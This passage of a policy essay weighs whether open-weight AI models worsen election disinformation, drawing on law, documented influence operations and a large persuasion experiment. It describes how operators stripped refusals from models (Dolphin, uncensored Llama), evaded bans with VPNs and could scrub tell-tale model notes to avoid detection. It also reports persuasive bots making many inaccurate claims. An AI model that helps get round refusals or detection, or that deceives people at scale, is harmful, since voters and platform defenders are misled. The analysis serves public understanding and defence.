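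The US government reached a similar position in July 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, concluded that the evidence did not definitively show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

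The agency found that people were already using open models to create disinformation, but that experts disagreed on whether the risk differed from that of proprietary models. It reported the argument about distribution and the main worry on the other side, that the volume of disinformation might overwhelm the platforms. It was a little more critical on political deepfakes, writing that open models had introduced some marginal risk to democratic processes, although they might not make matters substantially worse while closed models could produce the same fakes.

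Supporters of openness emphasised one half of the conclusion. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, welcomed the finding that concrete evidence did not support many of the reasons given for restricting open weights. That was fair, but NTIA also warned that such evidence might emerge only after a dangerous model had been released, when nobody could withdraw it. The models it studied are now very old, and President Trump revoked the executive order that led to the report in January 2025.

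### One fake recording

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight voice model, fakes a recording of a candidate for governor privately promising to close rural hospitals, and posts it two days before the election.

Developers can intervene only before release. They can test the model, train it to refuse to imitate well-known politicians, or build in a watermark, but users can often remove these protections. Ben Brooks, who leads policy at Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes open-weight image models, acknowledges this in a16z's *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*. His company's safeguards cut some vulnerabilities by up to 98%, but its tests covered sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery, which are recognisable without much context. Judging a cloned voice takes more context, because it may be part of a satire, a dubbed film or a fraud.

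The user can label the recording as fake or decline to make it, and is the only person in the example who knows for certain that it is false.

A website that hosts models can remove one built specifically to imitate the candidate. It can't delete copies people have already downloaded, and developers don't need such a site to publish a model. Mistral, a French company, released one through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator. A cloud company that notices a customer misusing a model on its servers can close the account, but the user may have made the recording on a laptop.

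The social network has the most options left. It can check whether the account is new or linked to others, limit how many people hear the recording while someone investigates, and then label or remove every copy. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that platforms share digital fingerprints of known fakes, so that an operator can't simply move to another site. But two days is very little time, the campaign's denial proves nothing by itself, and the network will be accused of interference if the recording turns out to be real. It also can't intervene when people forward the file in encrypted chats.

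Keeping a model closed does not necessarily prevent its use for disinformation. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice, made with a proprietary model, discouraged them from voting in the primary. Investigators traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant who admitted to commissioning them. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and the phone company that transmitted the calls agreed to pay $1 million. But in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges. The case was about as favourable to user liability as anyone could expect, because the culprit had been identified, lived in the United States and had admitted his role.

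### What American and European law requires

American law makes it hard to hold the social network responsible, because Section 230, passed in 1996, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. a16z rightly notes exceptions, including federal criminal law and content the platform helped create, but the fake recording would rarely fall under any of them. Members of both parties have proposed repealing the section, though a16z still treated it as current law in its 2026 guide.

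In 2024 California passed laws to regulate both platforms and users. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and another allowed lawsuits against people who knowingly distributed it. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris advertisement using an imitation of her voice, challenged the laws, as did X and others. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down the platform law because it conflicted with Section 230 and the distribution law because it violated the First Amendment.

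These rulings complicate the argument that users and distributors are responsible, because Mendez rejected an attempt to hold each of them legally responsible. They are trial-court decisions, so they don't bind other courts, and a narrower law might survive. They also leave defamation and fraud law intact. But they show how hard it would be for a general law against election deepfakes to survive in US courts, whoever it targets.

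The European Union puts more of the burden on distributors. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act regulates how platforms run their services, without making lying illegal or making platforms liable for every false post, which is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue check marks, which Kapoor and Narayanan had blamed for the Pentagon hoax, deceived users about who was behind an account.

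But the EU also places duties on developers. Its AI Act requires those with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. One of the risks it lists for assessment is "harmful manipulation", which includes using a model to distort the beliefs of large populations. Meta refused to sign the code, but the law still applies to it. A small voice model like the one in the example would probably fall below the threshold for these duties. The AI Act's separate rules on marking synthetic audio could cover it, but an anonymous user can ignore them or remove the mark.

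### When nobody has to answer

If the person who made the recording works for a foreign government under a false name, the candidate can't realistically sue them. In the United States, Section 230 would usually protect the social network, and a16z's presumption would usually protect the developer too. The recording could therefore deceive voters and the candidate could lose, without anyone being held liable. This is a problem by a16z's own standard, since the firm writes that people will see AI as unsafe if someone can use it to break the law and escape liability entirely.

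The firm's first answer is to give enforcement agencies the staff, money and technical skill to find wrongdoers. It calls liability rules without those resources "paper tigers". Better enforcement would help against domestic offenders such as scammers, but not much against an intelligence officer in Moscow.

a16z's free-speech argument is stronger. The firm thinks the First Amendment probably protects AI output, and that developers who fear lawsuits will censor lawful speech. One could add that free countries already tolerate many harmful lies for which nobody is liable, because the alternative is to let officials decide what is true. On this view, the gap in liability is partly deliberate, and AI doesn't change the reasons for it. I think this is the best defence of leaving most false political speech unpunished, but it doesn't justify ignoring a tool that lets foreign agencies produce much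 more of it.

The other main reply is that liability would be costly for small developers. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) warned that liability for downstream harm would fall hardest on open developers, and many of the same researchers repeated the point to NTIA in a submission from Stanford HAI (2024). These developers would pay for risks they can't control. Black Forest Labs has four lawyers, and Brooks counted about 1,800 state and federal bills in 2026. Developer liability in one country would also do nothing about weights that are already public, or about models from countries that don't enforce it.

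These are good reasons not to hold developers responsible for everything that strangers do with their models. They are much weaker against lighter duties, such as testing how useful a model is for influence operations and publishing the results before release. Brooks himself told Perault that many transparency proposals are heading in the right direction. He objects mainly when governments start to define how much risk is acceptable.

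Developers could also help pay for the defences they want others to run, which would not require a court to identify the person behind a fake account. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that relying on platforms, journalists and fact-checkers pushes the costs of generative AI onto third parties. They suggest that AI companies fund shared tools for removing deepfakes, as Facebook did for victims of non-consensual imagery, or pay higher taxes to support public ones.

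## What influence operations and experiments show

If Zuckerberg and LeCun are right, large platforms should catch most influence operations, and if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, making text easier to produce should do little to help operators find an audience. There are now enough documented cases to check both predictions, though for nearly all of them there is data on how far something spread, and for very few is there data on whether anyone believed it.

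### The 2024 elections

LeCun told senators in 2023 that mass misuse of open models had not happened, and the 2024 elections were the first big test of whether that would last. In December 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, published the company's assessment. PetaPixel's *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* (2024) quotes him as saying that during the year's major elections, ratings of AI content about politics and social topics made up "less than one percent of all fact-checked misinformation". He also told reporters that covert networks had largely failed to build a significant audience on Facebook and Instagram or to use AI effectively (Carrier Management, 2024). Meta did catch several attempts to spread election disinformation with deepfakes, but it found the volumes low and its existing policies sufficient, according to Axios' *Elections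 dodge deepfake threat* (2024).

The 1% is a share of the verdicts that Meta's fact-checking partners reached, and doesn't measure how many people saw the content. A post counted only if a fact-checker reviewed it and recognised it as AI-made. Recognising AI is fairly easy in a strange video of a president and very hard in a three-sentence comment. A network of fake commenters who only give opinions would hardly appear in the figure. The figure is decent evidence that AI fakes did not swamp fact-checkers in 2024, but weak evidence about text. Meta has since ended its US fact-checking programme, so it can't produce the same figure for later American elections.

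Kapoor and Narayanan tested their own prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For the other 39, four of which were financial scams, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. One supposed deepfake turned out to feature a hired stage actor.

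This is good evidence about single fakes. Someone who wants one false recording of a politician has never needed AI, and the essay cites a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the US election in which crude edits made without AI were seven times as common as AI content. But the cost of one video is a poor guide to the cost of a hundred thousand different comments. The database also depends on what journalists noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may be missing many entries, although they point out that another list, which started earlier, has only 133.

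*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make political content, helps explain why so much of it was not deceptive. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because they want to limit their legal and reputational risks. This partly supports a16z, since it suggests that fear of consequences restrains people who work under their own names, but it gives no reason to expect the same restraint from someone running fake accounts.

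### Two operations that ran open models

In September 2024, Linvill and Warren (2024) of Clemson University described in *Digital Yard Signs* a network of at least 686 fake accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times that year. The accounts posed as American conservatives and replied to real users' posts, mostly supporting Donald Trump and attacking Democratic candidates. They also chatted about hockey and baseball, probably as camouflage. They rarely stated outright falsehoods but misled readers about who was speaking and how many people agreed, so a fact-checking system would have found very little.

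The network started on OpenAI's models and switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, an open-weight model whose creator had tuned it to refuse fewer requests. Linvill and Warren know this only because some of the posts revealed which model had generated them. In May one account told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. Later posts included Dolphin's name, and some mentioned saving kittens, a phrase from an instruction that Dolphin's creator had published to stop the model from refusing requests.

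By mid-September the posts had earned 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost for every 53 posts. These counts slightly understate the reach, because a reply under a popular post gets some views even if nobody likes it. A typical post had several dozen views, which suggests a few million views in total. Even so, Linvill said in Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) that such posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters.

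The operator had already launched the network with a closed model, so Dolphin, the open one, was clearly not necessary. Dolphin refused fewer requests, and no provider could ban the operator's account. Output rose sharply from mid-June, around the time of the switch, but this was also just before the debate between Trump and President Biden, so the change of model may have had nothing to do with the increase.

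AI of either kind made the operation cheaper, though perhaps by less than expected. A person writing one reply a minute would need about 2,200 hours to write 130,000 replies, a little over a year of full-time work. At $15 an hour, that would cost roughly $32,500. A campaign or a government could afford that, but might not spend it on an operation that earned 3,131 likes.

The case is more awkward for Zuckerberg's argument. X presumably had far more computing power than the operator, and it could see every post. Yet Linvill and Warren found no sign that it had suspended any of the network's accounts, even though some had publicly announced that they were language models. Whether X failed to notice or didn't try, it did not check this bad actor despite its greater resources.

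A Russian network called CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, has been much more successful. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes more than 300 new websites to it in 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets in countries such as the United States, France and Germany. The threat-intelligence company thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

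Recorded Future also thinks that CopyCop runs an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on its own servers to write its articles. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong. Dougan told a meeting in Moscow about using an uncensored Llama model, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on. A script he showed on French television uses a program for running models locally. One article on a fake Texas news site still contained the model's note that its knowledge ended in January 2023, which is close to the cutoff for that generation of Llama, but the exact version is a guess. According to the US Treasury and *The Washington Post*, the GRU helped pay for the servers.

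The open model made Dougan independent of Western AI companies, whose models he complained were no good at amplifying Russian news. CopyCop also added sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which is much easier with a language model. But Recorded Future judged the improvements in CopyCop's methods marginal overall. It suspects that removing the model's refusals also made it worse at following instructions, which would explain why the sites kept publishing the model's apologies and requests for clarification.

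Researchers often rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for content that triggers a policy response or another concrete act such as violence. A 4 means that mainstream media have picked up the story, and a 5 means that celebrities or politicians are amplifying it. CopyCop routinely reaches 3 or 4 and has reached 5.

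Most of that reach came from people with followers rather than from Llama, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. The stories that spread widely were forged documents, deepfake videos and interviews with fake whistleblowers, which a group of pro-Russian influencers promoted. Llama mainly rewrote ordinary news to fill the sites. Of 35 new American sites, only six had carried an original CopyCop story or appeared on social media. The filler has some value, because a forged exclusive looks more credible on a news site that also covers entertainment and technology.

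CopyCop may have found a use for bulk text that does not need human readers. If hundreds of sites repeat a claim, a chatbot that searches the web may treat it as confirmed, and developers may train future models on it. Dougan has said he wants to influence AI models this way. Recorded Future warns about the tactic but does not measure how often it works. If it does work, the shortage of human attention would protect people much less than Kapoor and Narayanan assumed.

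### The widest reach with a closed model

OpenAI bans influence operations from ChatGPT and publishes reports on them. None of the five it described in May 2024 scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). More recent operations have scored higher. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, built around a supposed expert institute in Israel. The institute's website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of 3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

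On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian operation. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) says the company rated them 5 and 4, and that they were the first campaigns it had reported that it considers high-impact.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local staff did genuine research and apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But they mostly asked ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. In one, they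 claimed to have posed as the local education authority in emails to schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

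The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and pitched their work to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in roughly a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

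That difference is about the best available evidence for the argument about distribution. The same people, using the same model, reached far more readers when a real publication carried their work. OpenAI wrote that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. But better writing can also help an operation get distribution when editors decide who gets an audience, and AI did help the Iranians get past the editors. Linvill told NPR that it gave them language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and they also used it to draft their pitches.

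As with the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, people who wanted to deceive could still use a closed model. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators used VPNs to disguise their location. The Iranian articles kept appearing for 15 months. A defender of open models can fairly point out that the operation with the highest rating OpenAI has given used a closed model.

### Why the published cases can't be counted against each other

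Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that OpenAI could see what the Russians typed, including their reports to their bosses, which shed light on campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If they had written those reports on a downloaded model, no AI company would have had a record of them, so it would be unfair to conclude from their use of ChatGPT that closed models are the bigger problem.

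Other closed providers look for misuse in the same way. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers eight months of operations that the company found among users of its Claude models, and influence operations are one of the report's seven categories. The companies can also combine their findings. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

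Investigators have to find self-hosted models by other means. The Clemson bots posted their own instructions, and Dougan talked about his methods in public. A more careful operator would have avoided both. Current models follow instructions much better than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and an operator can have a second model check each post for stray notes before publishing it. The known open-model cases are therefore probably the clumsy ones.

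Differences in detection rates can badly distort the totals. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Suppose that this is half of those using its models, and that researchers find only one in fifty of those using open weights. There would then be 60 operations using OpenAI's models, while two known open-model operations would imply a total of 100. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. LeCun's remark about the absence of mass misuse has the same weakness, because it relies on misuse being visible.

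The bias has limits, though. An operation that reaches millions of people leaves traces on social networks and in the press, so investigators would probably notice it even if they never learned which model wrote its text. Open models could well be behind many small undetected operations, and behind some known ones that nobody has linked to them, but they are less likely to be behind a huge one that everyone missed.

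Spending on AI-made political ads, in the 2026 US midterms or any other election, also can't settle whether open models worsen disinformation. It shows how large an audience the buyers paid for, but not whether the ads were false or whether their makers used open-weight models.

### From reach to changed minds

Even a 5 on the Breakout Scale means only that a story spread widely. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, a review of how AI is changing influence operations, Renée DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase their quantity and quality, but says that questions remain about whether they influence public opinion. Some of the uses she describes do not directly produce material for the public. Iranian state propagandists, for example, have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

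Experiments can measure changes of opinion directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest such experiment so far. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group. The models included small open ones and leading closed ones such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

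The stronger closed models shifted people's views by around 10 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined everything that made a model more persuasive, the average rose to about 16 points, and to about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and in the most persuasive setting roughly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

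The important result for open weights is that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ordinary fine-tuning on successful conversations had almost no effect. The gain came from a second model, which the researchers trained to predict how persuasive a reply would be. Llama wrote at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn, and the second model chose one. To train the second model, the researchers needed tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, which most operators would struggle to collect. But anyone could use such a model once somebody had published it.

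Larger models were more persuasive on average, but training a small model to persuade could make up much of the difference. This weakens Zuckerberg's assumption that bad actors with smaller models will be less effective. A platform's extra computing power also does not help someone already talking to a persuasive bot in a private chat.

The experiment doesn't show that such a bot would work outside the laboratory. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid to spend several minutes with the model, whereas someone scrolling past a reply on X looks at it for perhaps two seconds. Conversations were also 41–52% more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words, but the Clemson bots never answered anyone who replied to them, and the Iranian comments got few replies. To get a similar effect, an operator would first have to persuade strangers to stay in a conversation with the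 bot.
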